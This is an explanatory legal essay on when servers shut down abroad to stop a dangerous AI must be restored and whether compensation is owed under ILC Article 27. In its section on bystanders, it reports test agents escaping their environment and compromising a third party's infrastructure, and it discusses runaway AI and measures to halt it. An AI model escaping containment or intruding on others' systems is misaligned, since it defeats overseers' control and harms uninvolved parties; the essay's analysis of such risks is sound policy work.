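# Restoration and compensation after an emergency shutdown of foreign AI infrastructure

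## The emergency shutdown of foreign AI servers and the rule on its consequences

A takedown is an emergency act by which one state (the acting state) remotely or physically disables computing infrastructure in another (the host state). The target would be a dangerous AI system running on servers there, such as one that has escaped human control or one that criminals are using for a large cyberattack. Once the emergency has passed, the two states have to settle when the servers may run again and whether the acting state owes anyone money. The starting point in international law is Article 27 of the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (the ILC Articles), which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. No tribunal has yet applied Article 27 to a takedown, and much of what lawyers can say about takedowns is based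 on cases about a dam and a financial crisis.

Writers on AI policy already discuss such operations. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the rapid shutdown of a data center running a rogue AI among the capacities that authorities may need. It describes shutdown as fairly simple while the AI stays inside data centers, but perhaps impossible once it has spread to personal computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) goes further and describes a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, by means ranging from degrading a training run to physical damage. The triggers are a rival losing control of its AI and a rival keeping control but becoming too powerful. The legal plea discussed below suits the first trigger much better than the second, because it requires an established danger and not just a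 feared one.

A government can also stop an AI system by giving orders to a company at home, which differs from shutting down servers abroad. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access returned on July 1. Foreign users lost a service, but the United States had acted on a company under its own authority and had not touched any machines abroad. The paper also surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. The general law of state responsibility has to fill that gap for cross-border shutdowns.

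### Why the loss falls on bystanders

A dangerous system may run on machines whose owners had nothing to do with it. In July 2026, some 1,200 agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A government forced to act within those four days would have known which machines were affected but not who was to blame.

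Ordinary business arrangements spread the loss among still more parties. The operator, the company that runs a data center, may own neither the building nor the chips, and it often comes from a third country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value, and 537 of the projects involved a government or company from another country. These are first estimates from public announcements. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which suggests that finding out whose machines have been shut down could take some work.

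Another group is the cloud customers, the people, companies and governments that store data or run software on the operator's machines. They may not know where those machines are. Tech Policy Press' *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* reports that many companies affected by Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf had no meaningful presence in the region. The law of armed conflict governed those strikes, according to Just Security.

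The law does not protect any of these people from the harm. Countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make a wrongdoing state comply, may target only that state. The plea of necessity has no such limit. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, stresses that the plea requires no prior wrong by the state that suffers, and that a state can also invoke it after a natural disaster. Schaller adds that shutting down infrastructure that serves a whole region will also harm third states, and that an act lawful toward one state may still breach a duty to another.

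### What a takedown leaves to restore

What the acting state can later restore depends on how it disables the servers. A remote block leaves the equipment intact and in its owner's hands, and the acting state can end the block. The remaining harm is mostly lost time, from days without service, interrupted work, and the checks engineers must make before they trust the systems again.

In a seizure, the acting state takes custody or control of the equipment. It can still return the equipment, but AI hardware loses value in storage and may be damaged. The state may also have had access to customers' data, which returning the machines does not undo.

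A state that physically destroys servers cannot return them, but it can replace them or pay compensation. Any data without a copy elsewhere is lost either way. A single shutdown may destroy some servers and only disconnect others, so the question of restoration has to be answered separately for each server.

### The rule that a takedown breaks and the plea that excuses it

International lawyers distinguish primary rules from secondary rules. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) defines primary rules as those that impose obligations and set out prohibitions. Secondary rules determine when an act counts as the act of a state, what may excuse a breach, and what a state owes afterwards. A ban on interfering with computers on another state's territory would be a primary rule, while the requirement that a state repair the injury caused by its breach is a secondary one. The ILC Articles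 contain secondary rules and take the primary ones as given.

The primary rule most plainly at stake in a takedown is respect for the host state's territorial sovereignty. States agree that this rule covers soldiers and agents who cross a border, but they agree less about intrusions through a network. The United Kingdom has questioned whether sovereignty is a binding rule in that setting, though Arimatsu and Schmitt found in 2021 that no other state shared this view. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, traces the wider argument to a trade-off, because a strict rule protects a state from foreign intrusion but also limits what it can do abroad. If a purely remote block broke no rule, there would be no breach to excuse, and the question of compensation under Article 27 would not arise.

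If there is a breach, the acting state will probably plead necessity under Article 25 of the ILC Articles. The takedown must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The plea fails if the obligation rules it out, or if the acting state contributed substantially to the emergency. The acting state must meet all these conditions, and it is not the sole judge of whether it does. Unless otherwise stated, the analysis below applies to a state that meets them all.

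Pleas of necessity usually fail in court, so it is a large assumption that one would succeed here, but the positions of several states give it some support. Norway has told a United Nations expert group that a state injured by a wrongful cyber operation may, under certain conditions, disrupt that operation on infrastructure in another country, even if doing so infringes that country's sovereignty. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) lists France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland among the states that accept the plea in principle for cyber emergencies. These statements concern malicious cyber operations, so they apply to a runaway AI system only by analogy. Schaller looked in 2017 for cases in which a state had invoked necessity after a cyber incident and found none.

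A takedown violent enough to count as a use of force would fall outside this scheme. Under Article 26, no plea excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, and Schaller counts the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force among those norms. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, leaves open whether necessity can cover force. Any discussion of Article 27 after a takedown therefore assumes that the operation did not amount to a use of force, which is a generous assumption if it destroyed thousands of servers.

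### The two questions in Article 27

The ILC Articles are not a treaty, but the General Assembly took note of them in 2001 and commended them to governments, and courts have relied on them heavily since. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), which reprints the Articles with the Commission's official commentary, records 154 instances up to January 2010 in which international courts and other bodies referred to them.

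Article 27 covers all six "circumstances precluding wrongfulness" in the Articles, including necessity. A state may rely on one of these circumstances only "without prejudice to" two points. Paragraph (a) concerns whether the state must again perform the duty it broke, once the emergency is over or "to the extent" that it is. Paragraph (b) concerns whether the state owes compensation for any "material loss" that its act has led to.

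"Without prejudice" is a legal phrase meaning that a clause leaves a matter as it was. A state that has successfully pleaded necessity therefore cannot argue that the plea alone settled these two points in its favor. Article 27 neither requires the acting state to pay nor releases it from paying. A claimant who wants money has to find the duty to pay elsewhere, in a treaty, customary law or an agreement.

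The United Nations commentary explains that an obligation normally regains its full force once the emergency ends, but the Commission did not want to rule out that the facts excusing the breach had also ended the obligation permanently. The words "to the extent" cover a danger that fades gradually, when a state may have to resume part of its duty before it can resume all of it. The Commission thought the possible situations too varied to state generally when a state must pay compensation, and left the states concerned to agree on whether it is due and how much. Tribunals that had to decide without such an agreement have read paragraph (b) in opposite ways.

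Paragraph (b) refers only to "material loss", which the commentary describes as narrower than the "damage" that appears elsewhere in the Articles, without drawing the boundary between them. Material loss surely includes wrecked hardware but not an affront to the host state's dignity. The commentary also distinguishes the "compensation" in paragraph (b) from the compensation that a wrongdoer owes as reparation. Paragraph (b) concerns the adjustment of losses between a state that saved itself and others that suffered those losses.

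### An excused breach and a lawful act

Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether a takedown under necessity is lawful, or is unlawful but does not make the state responsible. Domestic criminal law has the same distinction between self-defense, which entitles a person to injure an attacker, and duress, which spares a person punishment for harm they were not entitled to do.

The wording of the ILC Articles suggests the first reading, since the plea precludes the "wrongfulness" of the act. The International Court of Justice leaned toward the other reading in 1997, in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case, after Hungary had abandoned its share of a dam project on the Danube and pleaded an environmental emergency. The Court rejected the plea on the facts, but added that even a valid plea would not have meant that Hungary "had acted in accordance with its obligations"; it would only have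 spared Hungary from responsibility. The United Nations commentary uses the phrase "a justification or excuse", which leaves both readings open.

Lahmann describes a scholarly dispute over whether the six circumstances make an act lawful or only remove responsibility for it. Helmut Aust would divide them into two groups. Consent, self-defense and countermeasures make an act lawful because each responds to something the other state did. Necessity would only remove responsibility, because a state can invoke it against one that did nothing. Federica Paddeu replies that states pleading necessity claim to have acted lawfully, not to have an excuse for breaking the law. During the drafting, several governments wanted the text to include the distinction. The United Kingdom worried that if the plea made an act lawful, the acting state would seem to owe no compensation. The Commission deliberately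 left the distinction out, but paragraph (b) of Article 27 partly addresses the British concern by leaving the question of compensation open on either view.

Whether necessity excuses a breach or makes the takedown lawful still affects how a claimant must argue for compensation. If the takedown remains a breach, payment seems a natural condition of the excuse. If it was lawful, the claimant needs a primary rule that requires payment for lawful conduct. Under one such rule, a state may take property for a public purpose but must pay for it, and the wrong then lies in the failure to pay. "Excused breach" is the safer name for a takedown under necessity because it follows the Court's words and does not assume that compensation is no longer owed.

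If the breach is not excused, the acting state owes full reparation for all the injury it caused. It must restore the situation that existed before (restitution), pay compensation for damage that restitution does not repair, and give satisfaction, such as an apology, for injury that cannot be measured in money.

### The example case

An invented case makes these rules easier to apply. All its figures are made up, and round on purpose.

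State A, the acting state, disables a data center in State B, the host state, to stop a dangerous AI system. A company from State C operates the data center and has cloud customers in B, C and D. C and D are third states, which suffer loss through their companies and citizens. Because the operator is foreign, A cannot simply order it to switch the machines off, as the United States could with Anthropic. The data center holds 20,000 AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. They were bought 18 months before the shutdown for $40,000 each, including servers and networking.

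| Fact | Number | At purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the data center, all dark for 40 days | 20,000 | $800 million |
| Destroyed, had been running the dangerous system | 5,000 | $200 million |
| Destroyed, had not been running it | 3,000 | $120 million |
| Undamaged | 12,000 | $480 million |
| Excused period (days 1 to 12) | 12 days | |
| Late period (days 13 to 40) | 28 days | |

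The danger ends on day 12, but A does not lift its block until day 40. During the first 12 days (the excused period), A can rely on its plea, and Article 27(b) leaves open who bears the loss. During the remaining 28 days (the late period), A keeps the servers shut down without an emergency to justify it, so the ordinary rules on unexcused breaches apply to any loss caused by the delay.

The standing assumption is that A could not have stopped the system without also destroying the 3,000 accelerators in the third row, which makes their loss the clearest example of a bystander's loss in the case. Without that assumption, their owner could argue that A had no excuse for destroying them, because the plea does not cover conduct that goes beyond what is strictly necessary. A customer in State D had a different kind of loss, because the takedown erased the only copy of its records.

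## Ending the shutdown and restoring service once the danger has passed

A successful plea of necessity only suspends the duty to leave the host state's servers alone. The United Nations commentary on Article 27(a) describes the effect as "merely preclusive", so the duty binds the acting state again once the emergency has passed.

The words "to the extent" mean that the justification for a shutdown can end piece by piece. On the first day of a takedown, it may be unclear which machines are running the dangerous system, and blocking the whole data center may be the only safe course. If engineers trace the system to one hall a week later, necessity then justifies blocking only that hall.

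A plea of necessity can end before the danger does, because it holds only while the takedown is the only way to meet that danger. The commentary counts cooperation with other states as an alternative, even if it is less convenient or costs more. Once the host state is able and willing to contain what remains of the system with its own engineers, the acting state can no longer plead necessity, even if the system is still on the disks.

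### Authority for a duty that revives

The oldest authority is the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces entered United States territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American-owned ship carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. The two governments settled the matter in an exchange of letters in 1842, agreeing that an overpowering necessity may suspend the respect one state owes another's territory. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, added that the suspension must last "for the shortest possible period" and stay "strictly confined within the narrowest limits imposed by that necessity". The parallel with a takedown is fairly close, since the British destroyed private property on foreign soil to stop a threat. But the raid was over quickly, so the governments never had to say when a continuing interference should stop.

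The clearest statement of the rule came from a dispute over the Danube. In a 1977 treaty, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a system of dams and locks together, with power plants at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and Nagymaros in Hungary. After intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty at an end, arguing among other things that a temporary necessity had become permanent because Czechoslovakia would not give up the substitute. Czechoslovakia dammed the river in October 1992.

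In *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that necessity had terminated a treaty. The judges held that necessity may leave a treaty dormant but cannot terminate it, and that when the emergency is over "the duty to comply with treaty obligations revives". They did not strictly need this point, because Hungary's plea had already failed on the facts, but the Commission relies on it in its commentary and an investment tribunal quoted it in 2005. A state that has temporarily shut down foreign AI infrastructure therefore cannot make the shutdown permanent merely because it fears the danger will recur. It would have to show a new grave and imminent peril.

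The case of two French officers is the closest parallel to the situation after a takedown, because France's delay turned an excused act into a breach. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace protest ship, in a New Zealand harbor. A 1986 agreement required two of them, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, to spend at least three years on Hao, a Pacific atoll with a French military base, and allowed them to leave only if both governments consented. In December 1987 France flew Mafart to Paris for medical tests without New Zealand's consent.

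The arbitrators in *Rainbow Warrior (New Zealand v. France)* (1990) accepted Mafart's medical evacuation by a majority. They treated it as a possible case of distress, a separate plea that covers saving lives, so the award supports the rule on necessity only by analogy. Among other conditions, they required France to resume compliance as soon as the medical emergency had passed. France kept Mafart in Paris, and the arbitrators found a continuing breach from February 12, 1988. France flew Prieur home that May without a good-faith attempt to get New Zealand's consent, and the arbitrators found no excuse even for that departure.

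Neither officer had to go back, because the three-year term had expired in July 1989 and a state can be ordered to resume a duty only while that duty is still in force. New Zealand's arbitrator dissented on that point, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France, New Zealand Try to Bury Rainbow Warrior Affair*. An acting state could not usually wait for its duty to expire, because the duty to respect another state's territory has no end date. It might be able to if the takedown also broke a treaty with a fixed term, such as an agreement to host government data for five years.

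### Fixing the date on which the danger ended

The acting state decides first whether the danger is over, because it controls the block, but a tribunal can later find that the emergency ended on an earlier day. The commentary's test is whether the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the danger. If a state keeps servers offline for three more days because of a credible scan result, its plea may therefore still cover those days even if the result later proves false. The plea probably does not cover an extension that happens because nobody has checked whether the danger remains.

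*Rainbow Warrior* shows how arbitrators can use medical evidence to date a breach to a particular day. Weeks of tests in Paris had produced no firm diagnosis when two doctors acting for New Zealand examined Mafart on January 25, 1988. Their report of February 12 concluded that Mafart could return to Hao at once, and the arbitrators dated the breach from that report. The arbitrators did not choose the date of the examination or an earlier one, although the doctors complained that two months of tests could have taken a week or two. New Zealand had tolerated the continuing treatment in the meantime.

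France's own medical report declared Mafart "unfit to serve overseas", partly on the basis of French military fitness rules. The arbitrators gave those rules no weight, because the agreement required Mafart to be on the island, not to work there, and a state's internal rules cannot excuse the breach of a treaty. By the same reasoning, an acting state could not justify prolonging a takedown by citing its own security regulations, even if they call for a longer quarantine. A host state that wants an early end date should send its own engineers and object as soon as they find machines clean, since a tribunal may take silence as tolerance.

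The end of a financial crisis is hard to date, and two tribunals hearing claims by foreign energy investors treated the end of Argentina's 2001 crisis differently. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* wrote in May 2005 that any necessity had ended by then, but it did not name a day. The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) held that the emergency ran from December 1, 2001 to April 26, 2003. It tied the start to a freeze on bank withdrawals and the end to the election of a new president.

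Argentina kept extending its own emergency legislation, so it lasted much longer. According to the United Nations volume, the tribunal in *Sempra v. Argentina* (2007) doubted that these extensions could be "easily reconciled with the requirement of temporality". An annulment committee set that award aside in 2010 for a different reason, but the doubt is sound, because a government cannot make an emergency last by declaring that it does. The *LG&E* method is the most useful for a takedown because it sets a fixed window, and each day of downtime falls either inside or outside it. Its value as a precedent is limited because the arbitrators chose their dates with years of hindsight and relied mainly on an emergency clause in an investment treaty.

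If the two governments disagree while the servers are still shut down, no court is automatically available to resolve the dispute quickly. In the Danube dispute, Hungary and Slovakia set up a group of experts in August 1993. Each side named one member and the European Commission named three. The Commission's experts recommended temporary measures in December, but the governments could not agree on them and reached a provisional arrangement for the river's water only in April 1995. Joint experts are a sensible model for a data center dispute, but a twenty-month wait for a provisional arrangement would be ruinous.

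Governments can also return property without settling who was right. In 1995 Canada seized a Spanish fishing ship, the *Estai*, on the high seas and defended the arrest as necessary to stop overfishing. Canada and the European Community then agreed that Canada would release the ship, and each side expressly reserved its position on whether the rules behind the seizure were lawful. An acting state could return servers on the same terms and leave the argument about dates for later.

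### Agreed conditions for stopping

A treaty could set in advance the conditions for ending a takedown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted such terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under their November 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce a halt. Article XII would let a member state take "Protective Actions" against a project that breaks the halt, ranging from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes.

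The acting state must publish a statement when the action begins, or as soon as security permits. The statement explains the purpose, identifies the targets, sets out the conditions for stopping, and commits the state to stop when those conditions are met. Any one of three events then ends the action:

- the coalition certifies that the dangerous activities have ceased;
- there is verified surrender or destruction of the chips or other equipment behind the project;
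- the acting state informs the coalition's technical body that it considers the threat over.

The ILC Articles do not require such a statement, but it would help a host state a great deal, because the acting state would have committed itself to a test before anyone knew which end date the test would support. Certification by the coalition could also end an action that the acting state wanted to continue. The draft also requires a state accused of misusing Protective Actions to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.

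The terms are weaker on restoring service. The action ends once the chips are surrendered or destroyed, but the owner then has nothing to restart, and Article XII has no step for returning equipment. An Executive Council reviews each action, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either country would help judge its own operation. The draft also relies on self-defense rather than necessity. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and for now its terms are a drafting model but not evidence of the law.

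### Returning the servers in stages

According to the commentary, an obligation may be back in force before the practical arrangements for resuming performance are settled. No tribunal has had to work out those arrangements for a data center. Applied to servers, Article 27(a) suggests the following order.

1. The acting state stops interfering. It lifts any network block and stops sending commands that keep machines switched off. This needs nobody else's cooperation, so delay here is the hardest to defend.
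2. It withdraws its access. A remote takedown may leave behind control software, extra accounts and copied encryption keys. If they stay in place, the acting state can shut the data center down again whenever it likes. For states that treat an intrusion as a breach in itself, the breach then continues even though every machine is running.
3. It returns seized machines and credentials. The operator also needs a list of every password and key that the acting state saw, because returning a credential does not remove copies of it.
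4. It releases the clean sections first. Machines that had no connection to the dangerous system should not wait for the last suspect disk.
5. It gives the host state what it needs to check the rest. That includes a description of the files to look for, a record of the machines the system reached, and a log of the acting state's own changes.

Different sections of the data center can be at different steps. The acting state may still need access to a suspect hall after giving up all access to the others.

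Handing over information is likely to cause the most friction, because the technical details may reveal how the acting state's intelligence services found the system. Without those details, however, the host state's engineers may search for weeks while the acting state insists that the danger continues. The host state could argue that Article 25 bars a state from pleading necessity if it contributed substantially to the emergency, and that an acting state that withholds the means of checking the servers is helping to prolong the uncertainty on which it relies. No tribunal has applied the rule in this way. As a compromise, the acting state might give the details only to a few cleared engineers or to a neutral third party. France and New Zealand did something similar in 1988, when a Dutch official visited Hao and reported to both governments on Prieur's situation there.

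### Storage that may still hold a copy

Disks are harder to clear than accelerators. The files that make up an AI system can stay on a disk indefinitely, and anyone who copies them to suitable machines can start the system again. The files may be in a backup, under a misleading name, or inside a cloud customer's encrypted volume that the operator cannot read, so engineers can rarely prove that no copy remains.

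That doubt alone does not entitle the acting state to hold every disk, because the plea requires an established danger. The state would need evidence about particular disks, such as logs showing that the system wrote to them. The plea could then continue to cover those disks after the accelerators are back in service.

Even then, control by the acting state has to be the only way to contain the danger. The host state could seal the disks and let customers copy out their own files under supervision. Wiping the disks would be quicker, but it would destroy the customers' data, and a state can hardly call wiping the only way while sealing is possible. The case for holding the disks is also much weaker if other copies of the system are already circulating, because locking up one copy then protects very little.

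Scher and colleagues start from the opposite presumption. Under Article VII of their draft agreement, AI hardware must stay off if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about its use, and inspectors must keep verifying that it is off. Under the ILC Articles, by contrast, a state that wants to continue a takedown has to establish the danger. The draft's presumption is easier to defend if a single surviving copy could cause a catastrophe. But states that joined the agreement would have accepted that presumption, and a state that shuts down infrastructure abroad cannot impose it on others by pleading necessity.

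### Whether the acting state must rebuild

Lifting the block does not restore the 8,000 accelerators destroyed in the example case. Whether Article 27(a) requires State A to replace them depends on which obligations resume when the emergency ends.

On a narrow reading, only the original obligation revives. State A had a duty not to interfere with infrastructure in State B, and it complies once it stops interfering. This reading fits the arbitrators' distinction in *Rainbow Warrior* between a breach that is complete at once and one that extends over time. Keeping Mafart in Paris was a continuing breach, whereas destroying a chip is complete at once, even though the owner feels the effects for years.

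On a broader reading, the acting state must also undo any lasting effects of its takedown. The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitrators required France to re-establish the original situation, so it had to fly Mafart back, not just refrain from further removals. They also noted that ending a breach can require positive action, such as releasing hostages. The United Nations commentary accepts that a state must sometimes restore the earlier situation even after a lawful activity.

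The broader reading goes too far when applied to destroyed equipment. France had promised to keep the officers on Hao, so returning Mafart would have carried out that promise, but a duty not to interfere includes no promise to supply data centers. According to the commentary, any duty to restore after lawful conduct comes from a primary rule, which the claimant would have to find elsewhere. The broader reading would also make Article 27 contradict itself, or nearly so, because State A would have to replace accelerators that cost $320 million while paragraph (b) leaves open whether it owes any money for them.

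The International Court of Justice was cautious about ordering construction even where a treaty required it. By 1997 the Gabčíkovo plant had been running with the substitute dam for almost five years, and neither side still wanted the kind of power generation for which Nagymaros had been planned. The judges wrote that it would be "altogether out of touch with reality" to order the original works completed and the substitute demolished. They held that joint management should resume unless the parties agreed otherwise, and required the two governments to negotiate the rest.

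A server may be physically intact but unable to start because the acting state altered its firmware or encrypted its disks with a key that only that state holds. This case falls between a blocked server and a destroyed one. The broader reading is better here because the lock continues to stop the machine from working, and only the acting state can readily remove it. Handing over the key is therefore part of ceasing to interfere.

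Article 35 requires restitution only if the takedown was an unexcused breach. Even then, the acting state need not do what is materially impossible, or what would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. Cessation, the separate duty under Article 30 to end a continuing breach, has no proportionality limit, so the expense of releasing servers does not entitle a state to keep blocking them.

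| Condition of the server | Valid plea, danger now over | Takedown never excused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked but undamaged | Lift the block | Lift the block |
| Locked by altered firmware or encryption | Remove the lock, on the better view | Remove the lock |
| Seized | Return it | Return it |
| Destroyed | No duty to rebuild under Article 27(a); compensation remains open | Full compensation where restitution is impossible |

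For a seized machine, cessation and restitution both mean returning it, and the commentary gives the return of seized objects as an example of this overlap.

### The excused and late periods in the example case

In the example case, State A's block becomes an ordinary breach on day 13, although State A has done nothing new. Mafart's stay in Paris likewise went from an excused absence in December to a breach in February.

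State A must then end the block immediately, and it owes full reparation for the injury the delay causes. State B may also ask for assurances that the breach will not recur, such as confirmation that State A has removed its remaining access.

State A would probably contest the date. It could argue that its engineers had no reliable report until, say, day 20, and that the late period should start only then, as the breach in *Rainbow Warrior* started with the doctors' report. State B would answer that a state cannot gain time by investigating slowly. State B could also claim an earlier date for part of the data center. The example case assumes that State A could release nothing before day 12, but if some accelerators had been demonstrably clean on day 8, their late period would start on day 9 under the words "to the extent".

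All 8,000 lost accelerators and the records of the customer in State D were already gone before day 13, during the excused period, so their owners cannot base a claim for them on the delay that followed.

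## Deciding whether compensation is owed

The owners of the 8,000 destroyed accelerators can recover only if State A owes something for the takedown itself. That depends first on the legal ground for the takedown. The most likely ground is necessity, but State A might instead rely on State B's consent, an earlier wrong by State B, self-defense or the law of war.

| Legal ground | What State A owes State B | What State A owes third states |
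|---|---|---|
| Necessity, accepted | Left open by Article 27(b) | Left open by Article 27(b) |
| Necessity, rejected | Full reparation | Full reparation for breach of any duty owed to them |
| Consent of State B | Only what the two states agreed | State B's consent does not waive their rights |
| Valid countermeasure against State B | Nothing | Full reparation for breach of any duty owed to them |
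| Self-defense | Nothing if State B was responsible for an armed attack; disputed if it was not | Left open by the ILC Articles |
| Armed conflict | Nothing for a lawful attack; compensation for an unlawful one | The same, even if the owner is neutral |

### When necessity fails or does not apply

If a tribunal rejects the plea, the takedown was a breach from the start and no period is excused. Under Article 36 of the ILC Articles, quoted by Paparinskis (2024) in *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*, compensation covers any financially assessable damage that restitution has not made good, including lost profits if the claimant can establish them. State A would be responsible for all 8,000 accelerators, bought for $320 million, and for 40 days of downtime instead of 28.

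A state whose plea fails does not always have to pay a large sum. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice found that both states had acted wrongfully and suggested that they drop their financial claims against each other as part of an overall settlement. State A might hope for a similar outcome if State B had broken a duty of its own, for example by ignoring clear warnings about the system.

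If State B consents to the operation, State A does not breach its obligations to State B, provided it stays within the agreed terms. The United Nations commentary accepts that a state may consent even to a foreign military presence for a lawful purpose, so State B could let State A's engineers or soldiers into the data center. Article 27, which leaves open the question of compensation, formally covers consent too. But State B can bargain for payment before it consents, and if it does not, it has a weak claim afterwards. State C may still have a claim if it can identify a duty that State A owed to it and broke.

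A countermeasure is lawful only if State B has broken international law, for example by knowingly letting others attack State A from its territory. If State B has done so and State A keeps to the other limits on countermeasures, State A owes it nothing. If State A is mistaken about State B's conduct, the shutdown is an ordinary breach, because a state that takes countermeasures bears the risk of its own misjudgment. Destroying hardware is hard to defend as a countermeasure, since countermeasures should as far as possible allow both states to resume their obligations later.

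Self-defense requires an armed attack, and a state that lawfully defends itself owes the attacker nothing. But an AI system that has escaped its makers acts for no government, so State B may not have attacked anyone. States disagree about whether self-defense permits force on State B's territory in that case.

Article 26 rules out any excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, and the United Nations commentary lists the prohibition of aggression among the peremptory norms that states clearly accept. A state therefore cannot excuse a takedown that amounts to aggression. States cannot set aside such a norm even by treaty, so it would make little sense to let one state do so alone by pleading an emergency. Bombing a data center and sending troops to hold the site might count as aggression, while a network block almost certainly would not. Lawyers dispute whether minor uses of force also breach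 a peremptory norm.

After an act of aggression, Article 27(b) does not apply, and State A owes full reparation however real the danger was. If the breach is serious, other states must cooperate to end it and must not recognize the situation it created or help to maintain it.

In an armed conflict, what an attacker owes depends on the law of war. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, United States forces cut telegraph cables off Cuba that belonged to a British firm, the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company. Britain, which was neutral, claimed the cost of repairs. In 1923, arbitrators rejected the claim because the cables served Spain's communications and a belligerent may cut its enemy's communications, whoever owns the lines.

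A foreign company whose servers support the host state's army is in much the same position as the cable company. The award helps State A less in the example case, because a data center does not help State B fight merely by running a runaway AI system, and State A cannot turn an emergency into a war by calling it one.

By 1923, governments had already agreed on a different result for some cables. Article 54 of the 1907 Hague Regulations covers submarine cables that connect occupied territory with neutral territory. An occupying army may seize or destroy them only when absolutely necessary, and must restore them and pay compensation when peace comes. No treaty contains a similar rule for data centers that a claimant could invoke after a takedown.

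### Three readings of Article 27(b)

If a plea of necessity succeeds, whether compensation is owed depends on Article 27(b), whose drafters twice left the question open. The Commission's 1980 draft, prepared under the Italian jurist Roberto Ago, provided that an excuse did not prejudge any question of compensation for damage. It applied to consent, force majeure (an irresistible event that makes compliance impossible), distress and necessity. It left out countermeasures and self-defense, where the state that suffers the loss has itself done wrong. Under James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who led the project to completion in 2001, the Commission extended the reservation to the whole chapter and replaced "damage" with "material loss".

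In 1980 the Commission was also working on liability for harm caused by lawful activities, and that work could have addressed the unanswered question. It ended in 2006 with principles on accidents from hazardous activities, such as a chemical spill that crosses a border. The principles do not cover a state that deliberately damages foreign property to prevent something worse.

Three readings of the final text compete:

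- **It only reserves the question.** State A owes nothing for the excused period unless it agrees to pay or the claimant finds a duty to pay in another rule.
- **It makes payment a condition of the plea in some cases.** State A must pay for at least the 3,000 accelerators that had not been running the dangerous system, bought for $120 million.
- **It covers only loss after the emergency.** State A pays for the 28 late days and for none of the destroyed equipment.

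The weakest reading limits payment to losses suffered after the emergency. Keeping the servers blocked once the danger has passed is an ordinary breach, and Articles 31 and 36 already require compensation for it, so paragraph (b) would add nothing. This reading also conflicts with the fourth paragraph of the United Nations commentary, which distinguishes paragraph (b) from compensation for wrongful conduct.

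The commentary's fifth paragraph is the best support for treating payment as a condition. It calls paragraph (b) "a proper condition, in certain cases", for allowing a state to rely on an excuse. Without that condition, a state might shift the cost of defending its own interests onto "an innocent third State". The word "innocent" matters because it fits State B better if State B had no warning than if it had ignored the problem for weeks.

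But the sixth paragraph leaves the states to agree on when compensation is payable, and a clause that leaves "the question of compensation" unchanged can hardly settle whether compensation is owed.

Treating payment as a literal condition of the plea would also have an odd result. State A could meet every requirement of Article 25 on the day of the takedown, then lose its excuse months later by refusing to pay. The takedown would become wrongful retroactively, and State A would owe full reparation for an act that was excused when it was carried out. It makes more sense to treat payment as a possible consequence of a valid plea, with the claimant still needing a separate legal basis for it.

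That leaves the claimant in a poor bargaining position, because State A has no pressing reason to offer money once it has averted the danger.

### What courts and arbitrators have made of it

To support its fifth paragraph, the commentary cites Hungary's concession in the Danube case that even a valid plea would leave it with a "duty to compensate its partner". A government's admission against its own financial interest is some evidence of what states think the law requires. But the judges only recorded the concession and did not have to apply it, because Hungary's plea failed. Hungary also owed its duty to a treaty partner that had already spent heavily on a joint project, while State A may have had no dealings with the data center's owners.

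A 1905 award gives claimants firmer support. Venezuela, fearing a conflict with Colombia, had gone back on part of a concession it had granted to a French company, the Company General of the Orinoco. The umpire accepted that Venezuela could put its own preservation ahead of the contract, but held that it then had to compensate the company. He was deciding an actual claim over a foreign company's loss, though the company had a contract with the state that harmed it.

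Most modern rulings come from Argentina's financial crisis. Argentina had promised gas companies tariffs calculated in dollars, and it abandoned that promise in 2002. American investors sued under a 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. Argentina had two defenses that are easy to confuse:

- **The treaty's emergency clause.** Article XI allowed either country to take measures necessary for the "protection of its own essential security interests". If it applies, the measures fall outside the treaty's promises, so there is no breach.
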